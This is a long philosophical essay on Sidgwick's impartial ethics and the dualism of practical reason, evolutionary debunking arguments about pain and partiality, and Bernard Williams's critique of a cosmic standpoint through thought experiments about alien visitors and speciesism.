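Sidgwick began with the rules that most people accept, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. He wanted to know whether any of them was self-evident, meaning that a person who thought about it carefully could see that it was true without deriving it from anything else. He set four tests:

- The terms of the principle must be clear and precise.
- It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
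- It must be consistent with everything else that seems self-evident.
- Other minds that are no more likely to be mistaken must not deny it.

Reflection is necessary because a strong feeling or a familiar rule can be mistaken for insight. People often recognise what is polite as quickly as what is right, even though politeness depends only on custom. The test of agreement follows from the idea that truth is the same for all minds. If another mind contradicts my judgement, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in that mind than in my own, I should be neutral for the time being. Sidgwick was thinking of other people, but the test doesn't exclude non-human minds capable of reflection.

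Most ordinary moral rules fail Sidgwick's tests for self-evident principles. For example, everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but not on whether a promise still binds a person who made it because of a lie. Other rules pass only because they are empty. "Reason should never give way to appetite" can simply mean that people ought to do what they judge they ought to do, without specifying what that is.

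### From one life to the universe

Three principles passed Sidgwick's tests. One is the principle of justice, that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different people. Sidgwick admitted that this gives little guidance, since it only requires someone who treats others in a way he would complain of himself to point to a relevant difference between the cases.

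The principle of prudence concerns a single life. A person's good on the whole is a sum of the goods at different times, and timing alone is no reason to care more about one part than another. It can be sensible to prefer a pleasure today to a greater one in ten years if the later one is uncertain, but not just because today's comes sooner.

Sidgwick then extended his reasoning about a single life to the universe. He thought we form the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of all beings that can feel. He found two claims about this sum self-evident. One is that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", except where more good is likely to come about in one case. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not only at some part of it. Together, these claims imply universal benevolence.

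The principle allows for differences in the size and certainty of goods. Suppose an hour of your time would produce 2 units of good for you if you kept it, or 5 for a stranger if you gave it away. Giving it away would produce 3 more units, so you should do that. But if your help has only a 30 per cent chance of working, its expected value is 1.5 units, and you should keep the hour. Sidgwick thought such considerations usually justify people in looking after those close to them, whom they are better placed to help.

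Sidgwick's argument depends mostly on the claim about what a rational being ought to aim at. A selfish person could agree that nobody matters more from the point of view of the universe, yet deny that he has to adopt that point of view. The comparison with a single life is also weaker than it looks. Someone who saves money in her thirties can enjoy it in her sixties, but if she gives it to a stranger, no one person bears both the loss and the gain.

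Sidgwick followed Bentham and Mill in counting every being capable of pleasure and pain, so his standard is impartial between species. He also thought it was true regardless of what anyone believes. The standard is therefore cosmic in two of the senses distinguished earlier, and it does not require superior minds.

Sidgwick needed a separate argument to establish what is good for anyone. He argued that the ultimate good is happiness, meaning consciousness that is desirable in itself. He rejected the view that a creature's well-being consists in its own survival or that of its group. He wrote that if all life were as undesirable as some parts of his own had been, whatever tended to preserve it would be simply bad. He would have accepted Enoch's assumption that survival is good, but only because he believed that human life on average contains more happiness than misery.

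Some people value knowledge, beauty or freedom apart from any happiness they bring. Sidgwick replied that on calm reflection he could justify valuing these things only by their contribution to happiness. He added that the public tends to honour a science roughly in proportion to its usefulness. He conceded that this argument was not conclusive, since several cultivated people disagreed. By his own test of agreement, he should have been less sure that happiness is the only good than that everyone's good counts equally.

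### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick also believed that a person could reasonably put their own happiness first. The historian of philosophy Jonathan Rée (2001) quotes Sidgwick's recollection that, although the greater good was preferable from the point of view of the universe, it seemed "undeniably reasonable for the individual to prefer his own". Sidgwick thought that the difference between one person and another is real, and that each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. Someone who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe can be led to admit that other people's is too, but a careful egoist never makes that claim.

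The conflict with universal benevolence comes from Sidgwick's further belief that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. The principle of prudence does not cause the conflict by itself, because it only forbids preferring a smaller good now to a greater good later. Sidgwick held both this belief and universal benevolence, and called their relation the profoundest problem of ethics, now known as the dualism of practical reason. The problem is especially awkward for him because his test of consistency implies that when two principles conflict, at least one contains an error.

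Sidgwick thought selfish people generally miss a great deal of happiness, but he could not show that duty and self-interest never conflict in practice. Sympathy makes many duties pleasant, yet most people feel it strongly for only a few others. When duty requires a man to give up his family's happiness as well as his own, his sympathy for them makes the duty harder. Sympathy also makes it painful to work among people in severe and lasting misery, which duty may require.

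A God who rewarded the dutiful would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, as would an impersonal law like the one Sidgwick found in Buddhism. But he had no intuition that either existed, only a wish, and many human wishes are not fulfilled. He concluded that without such a guarantee, people would still do their duty in ordinary cases. In the rarer cases where duty and self-interest conflict, reason could not decide between them, and people would act on whichever impulse was stronger.

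### Evolution as a tie-breaker

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, used evolution to settle Sidgwick's problem in favour of impartiality. They agreed with much of Street's argument that natural selection would have shaped human values without regard to their truth, but denied that the argument applies equally to all values. Selection would have favoured concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it is unlikely to have directly produced a belief in universal benevolence.

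Lazari-Radek and Singer traced the belief to reason instead. Reasoning helped human ancestors solve problems that threatened their survival, and the same ability lets people do advanced mathematics, which had no such use. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, quotes their suggestion that reason comes "as a package that could not be economically divided by evolutionary pressures". Creatures that could reason well enough to survive could also recognise moral truths that did not help them survive.

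De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for trusting an intuition. Careful reflection must produce a conviction that it is self-evident, other careful thinkers must agree independently, and it must have no plausible explanation as a product of evolution or another process that does not track the truth. In their view, universal benevolence meets all three. They claimed support for it from thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions. They argued that egoism fails the third condition because it has a plausible evolutionary explanation, which would leave benevolence without a rival.

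The evidence of agreement is weak. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, notes that these traditions mostly base kindness on social roles or on returning favours, which is very different from counting everyone equally. The traditions also widely regard some self-love as reasonable, so an egoist could cite them too.

Hauskeller objects that a belief which selection did not directly produce need not be true. If the belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability to reason, that explains why people have it without assuming that it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that people trust mathematical reasoning without requiring each theorem to have once been useful. The reply is reasonable if moral reflection resembles mathematics, but the package argument does not show that it does.

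They may also be wrong to target rational egoism, the view that people have reason to promote only their own good. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, notes that a thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so evolution might better explain why most people reject egoism. Selection favoured extra concern for oneself and one's relatives. Crisp agrees, and concludes that egoism resists this kind of debunking at least as well as benevolence does. If Kahane and Crisp are right, the evolutionary argument weakens the case for ordinary family loyalty but not for egoism or benevolence, the two sides of Sidgwick's conflict.

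### Kahane's dilemma

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about evolution and partiality. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally but does not specify what anyone's good is. To specify it, utilitarians rely on the belief that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since, as Street wrote, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

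The belief that suffering is bad therefore fails the same condition that was supposed to eliminate egoism. Without that belief, we are left only with the principle that if anything is good for individuals, we should count it equally for each of them. Some theories of the good might survive, such as that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, or pursuing artistic greatness while revelling in pain. A utilitarian could maximise one of these impartially, but the result would hardly be recognisable as the ethics of Sidgwick or Singer.

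De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated this problem and replied that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being equally, it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane answers with an analogy to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not go back to their disagreement, because they have lost their reason to think he is great at all.

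If evolution explains partiality, it is hard to deny that it also explains the belief about pain. A tendency to put oneself first affects behaviour only when combined with some idea of what is good for oneself. So if selection favoured partiality, it must have favoured it together with an aversion to pain and injury.

A utilitarian could say that evolution pushed people to believe that pain is bad and that reason, by good luck, independently confirms it. Kahane points out that parents can say the same about putting their children first. Skarsaune's defence of moral realism, which starts from the assumption that pain is bad, raises a similar difficulty. If philosophers may answer a debunking argument by relying on a deep conviction that pain is bad, others may rely on an equally deep conviction that their families come first.

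Giving up moral realism would also protect the belief about pain, since debunking arguments presuppose objective value. But it would protect partiality too, and universal benevolence would be very hard to defend if moral truth depended on human attitudes, most of which are partial. Kahane reports that Singer once told him he would be inclined to accept some form of antirealism if there were no other answer to the debunking argument.

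If the argument defeats partiality, it therefore also defeats the belief that suffering is bad, and any defence that saves this belief also saves partiality. Kahane advises utilitarians to defend their view on other grounds.

The belief about pain is less parochial than the belief about relatives, because it depends less on the history of one species. Lions, bonobos and bees would plausibly differ about what relatives owe each other, but almost any animal that can feel pain has reason to avoid injury. This doesn't make the belief about pain better supported, since selection would have produced an aversion to pain in all these animals whether or not pain was bad in an attitude-independent way.

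### What makes pain bad

Street and Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who defends objective value, draw opposite conclusions from the example of pain. Street thinks a painful sensation is bad only because the creature feeling it dislikes it and takes it as a reason to make it stop.

Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this is backwards. Someone with a terrible headache wants it to stop because it is bad, and would think it just as bad if he forgot whose headache it was. He could still think that it ought to stop, whoever is having it. If Nagel is right, pain gives everyone a reason to want it to end, which is close to universal benevolence.

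If Street's argument works, it is very hard to believe in objective value, accept the usual evolutionary account of human values and claim to know that pain is bad, all at the same time. Street gives up objective value. Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), was so confident of objective value that he concluded the evolutionary account must be false or incomplete. Biologists have good evidence for natural selection that has nothing to do with ethics, so Nagel rests a very large conclusion on a conviction about value. But that evidence gives much weaker support to particular claims about why people hold the values they do, which are the claims Nagel needs to dispute.

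Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, tries to explain the belief that pain is bad while still accepting evolution. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid injury. Believing that pain is bad would add little to that motive, and might do harm by making the animal seek relief when it should be protecting its young. So selection probably did not favour the belief directly. A debunker can answer that selection favoured the hatred and that the belief is a by-product of it.

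Bramble responds by asking why injury hurts. Perhaps it did not hurt our earliest ancestors, although they already hated pain whenever they felt it. Animals that happened to find injury painful then avoided injury better and had more young. On this account, natural selection made injury painful because animals already hated pain, so their hatred of pain needs another explanation. Bramble suggests that even simple creatures hated pain because it really was bad for them.

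Bramble considers a rival hypothesis on which the pain of injury and the hatred of pain evolved together. Evolving one hated feeling connected to many dangers would have been simpler than evolving a separate aversion to each. He replies that any feeling could then have played this role, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. This reply is not very convincing, because if animals had evolved to hate the feeling that we get from the smell of bread, they would presumably think that it deserved their hatred too.

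The rival hypothesis also explains more, since it gives the hatred of pain a function from the start. Bramble has to suppose that animals hated pain before pain had anything to do with injury, and he concedes that such a hatred might have some other explanation unconnected with value. If his account were true, it would free utilitarians from Kahane's dilemma, because they could debunk partiality and still trust their belief about pain. The account is possible, but at present there seems to be little reason to prefer it.

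It remains hard to explain why animals feel pain at all, since they could perhaps have avoided injury without feeling anything. Katz, in *Hedonic reasons as ultimately justifying and the relevance of neuroscience*, compares the capacity for happiness and suffering with the capacity for higher mathematics, and thinks we don't know why nature gave us either. But even if selection cannot explain why pain feels as it does, it may still explain why people judge the feeling to be bad.

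### Crisp's second thoughts

Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, and led an online discussion of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper when it came out. Crisp now leans towards their conclusion that benevolence is more secure than egoism, though mostly for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Sidgwick asks the reader to compare two acts that produce the same injustice, one of which also produces more happiness. If the acts differ in no other way, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier result. He then compares two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He is less sure that being one of the two people gives him any reason to favor himself.

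Crisp imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one are rational but willing to throw away value for no reason. Those of the other give no special weight to their own good and willingly sacrifice it for others. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful people than that of the unselfish ones. Egoism also requires a self that lasts through time and whose future matters specially to it. Crisp has come to take more seriously a Buddhist view on which there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self. On that view, a world with more happiness could still be better, but it is hard to see whose interests an egoist would be protecting.

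Crisp's cases give some support to impartiality. But the principle he calls undeniable applies only when other things are equal, and he allows that rights, desert or ties to family and friends might outweigh it. The principle does not show that the judge who would kill a city's children to save ten billion distant creatures is right. Other things are far from equal in that case, so a person could accept everything in Crisp's comparison and still think killing the children is monstrous.

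Crisp is also cautious about his own conclusions. Equally well-informed and careful philosophers disagree about egoism, utilitarianism and duties that do not depend on consequences. Crisp thinks they should therefore all suspend judgement, even though their own view will still seem true to them. Sidgwick's test of agreement had similar implications, and universal benevolence may not pass it.

### A morality that might have to be secret

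If the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, it may sometimes be right to break a useful rule as long as few people find out. Sidgwick began with the uncontroversial case of staying single. He thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be the greatest crime imaginable by utilitarian standards, given the usual belief that human happiness is superior to that of animals. Yet people do not blame someone who stays single, because there is no danger that everyone will do the same.

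Lying is different because the belief that it is wrong helps stop people from doing it, and that belief would weaken if everyone openly allowed convenient exceptions. So a lie might do good only if it stayed secret.

Suppose a man privately promises a dying friend that he will spend the friend's savings on a monument. The money would do far more good in a hospital, but if people learned that he had given it to one, they would stop trusting promises made to the dying. Sidgwick's reasoning suggests that the man might be right to give the money to the hospital secretly, and that everyone else might be right to condemn him if they found out. Sidgwick similarly said that some rebellions are justified, but that societies may need to condemn even those to keep people from rebelling without good cause.

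Sidgwick concluded from this reasoning that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret, and that a utilitarian might reasonably hope that most people would reject utilitarianism. He admitted that this was paradoxical, but thought the cases would be rare, partly because hiding one's actions damages the habit of honesty. He added that a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians would not need such secrets.

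Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow seems to forbid secret exceptions. Sidgwick replied that the principle behind such an exception can include the belief that few others will make it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have also defended him against Kant and more recent critics. According to the chapter summaries in Stafforini's *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, they distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. An act may be right because it has the best results, but people get better results by following simple rules than by trying to calculate them.

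The possibility of a secret morality affects how much human horror can count against an impartial standard. Even if the standard were correct, it might be useful for people to feel horror at some of the acts it permits, so their horror would not be surprising. But a utilitarian cannot dismiss an intuition just because it would be useful for people to have it, since almost any objection could be dismissed that way.

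Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, thought the need for secrecy came from a deeper fault in Sidgwick's theory. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) argued that the theory separates the dispositions that make people who they are from its justification for having them. A utilitarian may value loyalty because loyal people make the world happier. But the man at the bedside, if he is loyal, thinks that his friend's wishes matter in themselves. If he came to see his loyalty only as a means to happiness, he would no longer have the kind of loyalty that made it useful to be loyal.

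The theory and the loyalty therefore have to be kept apart. A few people could know the theory and encourage useful attitudes in everyone else. Williams called this Government House utilitarianism, after the residences from which British officials governed colonies. Alternatively, the same person could be a utilitarian in moments of calm reflection and a loyal friend the rest of the time. Williams doubted that anyone could keep this up. A person reflecting calmly still has friends and loyalties, and if they really set these aside, it is unclear why they should trust their judgment of what those attachments are worth.

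Sidgwick partly anticipated this. He wrote that aiming directly at universal good may not be the best way to achieve it, so benevolence might require people to act from other motives. Many people move between the two ways of thinking without much trouble. A mother can agree that children generally do better when parents favour their own, and still love hers without thinking about children in general.

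Her case is easy because reflection supports what she already feels. The man who made the promise has to believe that betraying his friend was right while keeping the kind of character that would make him ashamed of it. This counts against Sidgwick's confidence that a person can leave their particular attachments behind and judge them from the point of view of the universe. Williams did not believe such a point of view existed. But the man's difficulty does not show that universal benevolence is false, since a true principle could be hard to live by.

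## Williams's alien visitors and the denial of a cosmic standpoint

In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), a late lecture published after he died in 2003, Bernard Williams argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters or fails to matter. He then asked what would happen if humans met wiser, kinder aliens who wanted to improve them.

### Failing a test and having no test

Williams wrote that nearly everyone in Renaissance Europe believed human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. The poet Petrarch and his followers celebrated human beings as splendid creatures. Martin Luther thought they were fallen and helpless, but also that their fate was a central concern of God's. On both views, humanity had absolute importance, not just importance to human beings.

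Someone who looks at the night sky and feels that human life is trivial may think he has given up this belief. Williams thought that such a person still holds it, because he assumes that the universe has a scale of importance on which human beings score close to zero. Bertrand Russell wrote this way about the tiny earth and the pitiless expanses of space. His friend Frank Ramsey remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some people, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.

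Williams argued that people confuse failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. A pupil whose school holds no exams has no failure to be disappointed about. If there is no such test, human activities can have or lack significance only from the human point of view. Williams regarded the idea of absolute importance as a relic of an enchanted view of the world, in which people believed somebody was watching what they did.

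This is a good answer to cosmic despair but a weaker objection to moral realism. A realist can say that a headache is bad in the way that a diamond is made of carbon, and that neither fact depends on the universe caring about it. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Peter Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Savulescu makes roughly this objection, saying that people can believe suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order.

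Grau answers that Williams had argued against such beliefs elsewhere. In Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about, including their loyalties and habits of feeling. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau replies that imagination and reflection could bring such parents to care, in which case they had a reason all along. This reply works for many parents, but not for a parent whom no amount of reflection could move. Williams has to say that this parent has no reason to look after his child, which many people will find harder to believe than moral realism.

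### "It's a human being"

When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send for help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams thought that "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself in such cases. Critics call this speciesism. According to Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Richard Ryder coined the word to draw a parallel with racism, and any good definition of speciesism has to preserve the parallel. Singer's argument relies on it:

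- Equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
- Racism is wrong because it breaks this rule, giving some people's interests less weight on account of their race.
- Giving an animal's interests less weight on account of its species breaks the same rule.

Speciesism is therefore wrong for the same reason as racism.

Williams first argued that we can prefer human beings without believing that they have absolute importance, because they may simply be more important to us. Critics also say that a preference without a further reason is a prejudice. Williams responded by comparing how racists and defenders of humanity talk.

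Williams thought that few racists have treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason for discrimination. At first they discriminated without giving a reason, because their companions did the same. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about the intelligence or character of black people. Such claims could have counted as reasons if true, since intelligence might be relevant to a job, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the racist system going. People who favour human beings, by contrast, do so openly and do not usually offer any reason beyond "it's a human being".

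Williams doubted that anything else would help. Human beings have languages, literatures and technologies, but it is hard to see why this should settle who may eat whom. Insects are also astonishing in their variety, and the claim that it is better for human culture to flourish than for insects to flourish, and not just better in human eyes, relies on absolute importance again.

Savulescu replies that the difference between the two prejudices is accidental. A racist could drop his theories and say "because he's white", and a defender of humanity could start talking about souls. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but the comparison still fails, because a racist who gave up his false theories and went on favouring white people would still be a racist. Williams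 himself admitted that the difference did not prove the preference for humans innocent.

Williams also pointed out that animals cannot take part in deciding how they are treated. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they could take part in deciding. With animals, that is the only question there could be. This is a real difference from racism, but it concerns who can join the discussion, which infants can't do either, while Singer's argument concerns how much weight to give someone's pain.

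Singer would replace "human being" with other criteria. He thinks that killing a human being is usually more serious than killing an animal because most humans are persons, roughly meaning that they are rational, self-aware and able to see themselves as existing over time. He applies this test to each individual, so a newborn baby does not pass it. Williams asked why these properties should count when being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, since people also value human beings. If they count because a world that contains them is better, the argument again assumes a cosmic standard of value, one that favors qualities most adult humans happen to have.

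Singer can avoid this problem because, as a utilitarian, he believes that such properties matter only through their effects on what creatures suffer and want. Williams therefore turned to the utilitarian view of suffering.

### The ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". Utilitarians often make the observer benevolent instead of dispassionate. Williams considered a simple version, in which the observer takes on all the suffering in the world equally and wants there to be as little of it as possible. The device is supposed to correct a bias in human compassion, which fades with distance, whether in miles, family, nation or species. The observer's compassion doesn't fade, so we can improve our own by following it.

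One of Williams's objections concerns wild animals. Much of the suffering the observer sees is suffering that animals inflict on one another, which suggests that people should try to stop it. Utilitarians usually answer that this would be a poor use of time and effort. Williams thought this answer was a rationalisation, and that people reject the idea because it is crazy. But Grau quotes Jeff McMahan, a former student of Williams's, who is inclined to think that we have a reason to want all carnivorous species to go extinct.

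In his main objection, Williams considers what it would be like to do what the observer does. Taking on another creature's suffering means feeling it as vividly as one's own and having it as closely tied to one's reasons for acting. Anyone who did this for every creature at once, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare. If they acted on what they had felt, Williams thought, they would annihilate the planet, along with any other planet that contained as much suffering.

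Singer and Savulescu both reply that this argument works only against negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Suppose the creatures on a planet have 1,000 units of happiness and 400 of suffering between them. An observer who counts only suffering scores the planet at −400 and an empty planet at 0, and so prefers the empty one. An observer who counts both scores the inhabited planet at +600 and leaves it alone. Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would expect the second observer to want to destroy the world.

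Grau doubts that Williams, who knew Singer's work well, had forgotten about happiness. He thinks Williams chose the simplest version because he believed the objection applied to every version. Anyone who resembled a human being and really felt all that suffering would be in such torment that also feeling all the happiness would hardly console them. Grau compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to torture one small child to death to make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says he would not.

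The comparison supports Williams less than Grau suggests. Grau concedes that refusing to create a world is different from destroying an existing one. Alyosha also refuses to torture a child himself, and someone who refuses to do that is very unlikely to want to kill every child.

Williams's objection shows at most what would happen to a mind that felt everything at once. A doctor treating two hundred wounded soldiers with limited morphine can give it to those in the worst pain, whichever side they fought on. She does not have to feel all their wounds to do this, and could not do it if she did. If she felt them and begged someone to blow up the hospital, her plea would be evidence of her own state, and very little evidence about whether the soldiers' lives were worth living. So the objection defeats the view that impartial concern means feeling everything, but not the principle that equal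 interests count equally, which the doctor follows without feeling the soldiers' pain.

Williams also wrote that not caring equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Savulescu offers Singer as a counterexample, since Singer tries to care about all of it and still exists. As Grau says, recognising a duty to care equally is different from caring equally, and Singer has only recognised the duty. But this distinction also helps Singer, because the utilitarian principle requires only that recognition.

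Utilitarians used the observer to argue that impartiality is a corrected form of a feeling people already have. If no human feeling could extend that far, they need another explanation of why anyone should be impartial, perhaps an appeal to reason like Sidgwick's. Thomas Nagel preferred the appeal to reason when he reviewed Singer's exchanges with his critics in The New York Review of Books in 2010. He noted that Singer uses "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for a human capacity to give equal concern to all sentient beings, and does not believe that the universe has a point of view. Williams agreed that sympathy for other animals is a human disposition. On this reading, he and Singer disagree mainly about whether this disposition should take priority over the others.

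### Aliens who would eat us

Because no animal on Earth can argue with human beings about how they should behave, Williams imagined visitors who could. He discusses a story by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to argue for vegetarianism. If people may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then visitors as far above us as we are above cows may eat us.

Williams answered that this shows only that one argument for eating meat is bad, and he was not sure it shows even that. A meat-eater may care about an animal's absolute level of understanding, not the gap between eater and eaten. Suppose cows score 10 on some scale of understanding, humans 100 and the visitors 1,000. The visitors may eat us if a ten-to-one gap is enough to justify it, but not if it is wrong to eat anything that scores above 50.

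This answer works only if the meat-eater has a good reason to put the line at 50. The visitors could put theirs at 500 and say creatures below it don't understand enough to count. A line at 50 would also leave out infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, which may be why Williams did not want to rely on it. Savulescu thinks moral status increases by degrees, and Grau quotes him admitting that, on such a view, smarter people have more of a right to live.

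Williams thought that if the visitors proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not a right. This view explains why people may fight back without first finding a theory that permits it, but it also gives them no grounds for complaint against the visitors. Nobody complains to a tiger, because it could not understand. The visitors could, and most people would want to tell them that what they were doing was wrong.

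### Unforgettable disgust and benevolent management

Murderous aliens are too easy a case for Williams, and so are aliens who have simply come to help. In one of his harder cases, the visitors' faces seethe with what look like worms, but they turn out to be kind and want to live rather closely with us. A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally significant and their appearance is not. Williams then supposes that people never get used to them, and that the visitors also want, without aggression, to make the rest of the world more like themselves.

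People could agree with these visitors about honesty, promises and the relief of suffering and still be unable to live with them. Williams later suggested that creatures who shared every universal principle might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. A defender of impartiality can accept this, because lasting revulsion is a form of suffering and must be weighed along with whatever the visitors would suffer from our avoiding them.

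In another case the visitors are reasonably good-looking, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that societies become unstable when a species asserts itself too much or insists on its cultural independence. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices, and as much of our culture as they need. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want to join the visitors on principle, rather than because resistance was hopeless.

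Williams expected people to divide into collaborators, probably including the utilitarians, and resisters, who would organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". The resisters' appeal would be ethical, but that would not make "human being" an ethical concept, just as "Basque" is not one even though Basque separatists see their cause as ethical. The ethical concept in both cases is loyalty to a group or identification with it. Williams's main conclusion was that people already have such a concept for their species and use it whenever they help someone because she is human. They never have to state it because no other creature they know could have the same thought about its own kind.

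The story makes this loyalty intelligible, but it does not show that resistance seems right because of loyalty. Suppose humans discovered a planet of intelligent squid with an ancient, quarrelsome civilisation, and painlessly removed the parts of it that caused trouble. Many people would object to this as much as to what the aliens do, although loyalty to humanity gives them no reason to side with the squid. They may think that any creatures with a way of life should have a say in whether to keep it.

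Nagel suggested that morality might combine impartiality with respect for each individual's autonomy. Someone who held that view could join the resisters for reasons the aliens might share. Williams could answer that people respect the squid for being loyal to their own kind. That is plausible, but then people respect that loyalty from a standpoint that doesn't depend on which species people belong to.

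### Which side are you on?

Collaborators would need arguments that other humans could follow. Williams saw that if they appealed only to what is peculiar to humans, their position would be odd, like that of people who argued for Basque assimilation entirely from Basque tradition. He therefore supposed that they use principles they share with the aliens. If those principles require the two species to live together, and the aliens know that human prejudices lead to instability and injustice, the collaborators must be right that humans should give up those prejudices.

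Williams then supposed that the benevolent and farsighted aliens might study human history and conclude that the prejudices cannot be removed, and that their part of the universe will not improve until humanity is removed. He did not claim that the aliens would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he did not see how reluctant collaborators could be sure that their reluctance was not another self-serving prejudice. He thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

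Singer's answer, as Grau reports it, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever recommend removing humanity. But he holds that if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, people should put aside loyalty to their species, as they should loyalty to a tribe. Grau admires this candour. He is less impressed by Savulescu, who says that morality might require people to give up their lives but that self-interest could still justify them in refusing. Grau points out that Williams had asked whether a universal morality could justify resistance, whereas Savulescu justifies it only on non-moral grounds.

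Singer's slogan would not help anyone choose a side, since the resisters also think they are doing what is right. But Williams's question is not a much better guide. Germans who helped the Allies against the Nazis were in one sense disloyal to their country, and few people now think they should have decided by asking which side they were on. Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and he did not say that it always outweighs other considerations.

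The demand for certainty also applies to both sides, because a collaborator can't be sure that her reluctance is free of prejudice or that the aliens are. They are fair-minded by stipulation, but the people in the story could judge them only by their behaviour. If creatures who had always seemed kind proposed to kill everybody, that would be a good reason to doubt either their kindness or their judgement. A universal moralist, who would give the squid the same advice, can take this reason seriously without any loyalty to humanity.

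### How much loyalty can justify

Jeff McMahan was already a vegetarian when he became Williams's doctoral student. Williams made disparaging jokes about vegetarians, and McMahan was too intimidated to ask him why. For years he told people that there were no good arguments for eating meat, but that Williams must have one. In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan recalls that Williams's lecture on human prejudice was a profound disappointment, or perhaps a great relief.

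McMahan objects that special ties strengthen reasons to help much more than they strengthen reasons not to harm. A father has a much stronger reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger is almost as strong as his reason not to kill his child. So if belonging to the same species is a significant tie, it might justify saving a human being with severe cognitive disabilities before an animal with similar mental capacities, but it would not justify tormenting or killing the animal.

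He adds that ties differ in strength. Being someone's parent matters a great deal, but being a stranger's fellow citizen gives a person hardly any extra reason to rescue that stranger before another. McMahan puts shared species at the weak end of this range, next to shared race. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) had already defended moral individualism, the view that how we may treat a creature depends on its own characteristics, not on the group it belongs to. He rejected the idea that all humans have a higher status because higher mental capacities are part of human nature, even if some individuals lack them.

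McMahan's point about harm is convincing, and it makes species loyalty a poor defence of slaughterhouses. It is less clear that Williams meant to defend them. He allowed that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about how people treat animals, but he objected to the framework they argue from. Grau, who defends Williams's lecture, finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling. He claims only that being human can matter morally, and does not try to say when or how much.

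McMahan's distinction also limits what the resisters may do. Loyalty might entitle them to look after other human beings first and to turn down the aliens' offer, but it would not entitle them to kill aliens who had done nothing to them. They could fight back against aliens who attacked them, but self-defence would justify that regardless of species.

### Which humans count as human

Savulescu's most frequent complaint is that species is arbitrary. He says that being human means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain creatures, and that neither is important in itself. He imagines us discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us.

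Grau concludes instead that the people made of silicon would still count as human beings in the ordinary sense, which is older than genetics and includes ideas about how to treat someone. Jaquet, a critic of speciesism, makes a similar point about a case from the philosopher Travis Timmerman. A baby called Anomaly looks like any other but has a mutation that would prevent her from having children with a human being. She will also never be more intelligent than a dog. On some scientific definitions Anomaly isn't human, but Jaquet expects most people who favour humans to insist that she is and that the definitions are wrong.

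If the silicon people are human because they live among us and we respond to them as we do to one another, that answers the charge that people are attached to a chromosome, but it also means the boundary of humanity can move. Aliens who had lived with us for three centuries, married into families in some way and died in our wars might fall inside it, and "Defend humanity" would then be a strange slogan to use against them. Like this idea of humanity, the ordinary idea of race included ideas about how to treat people, and that was a large part of what was wrong with it.

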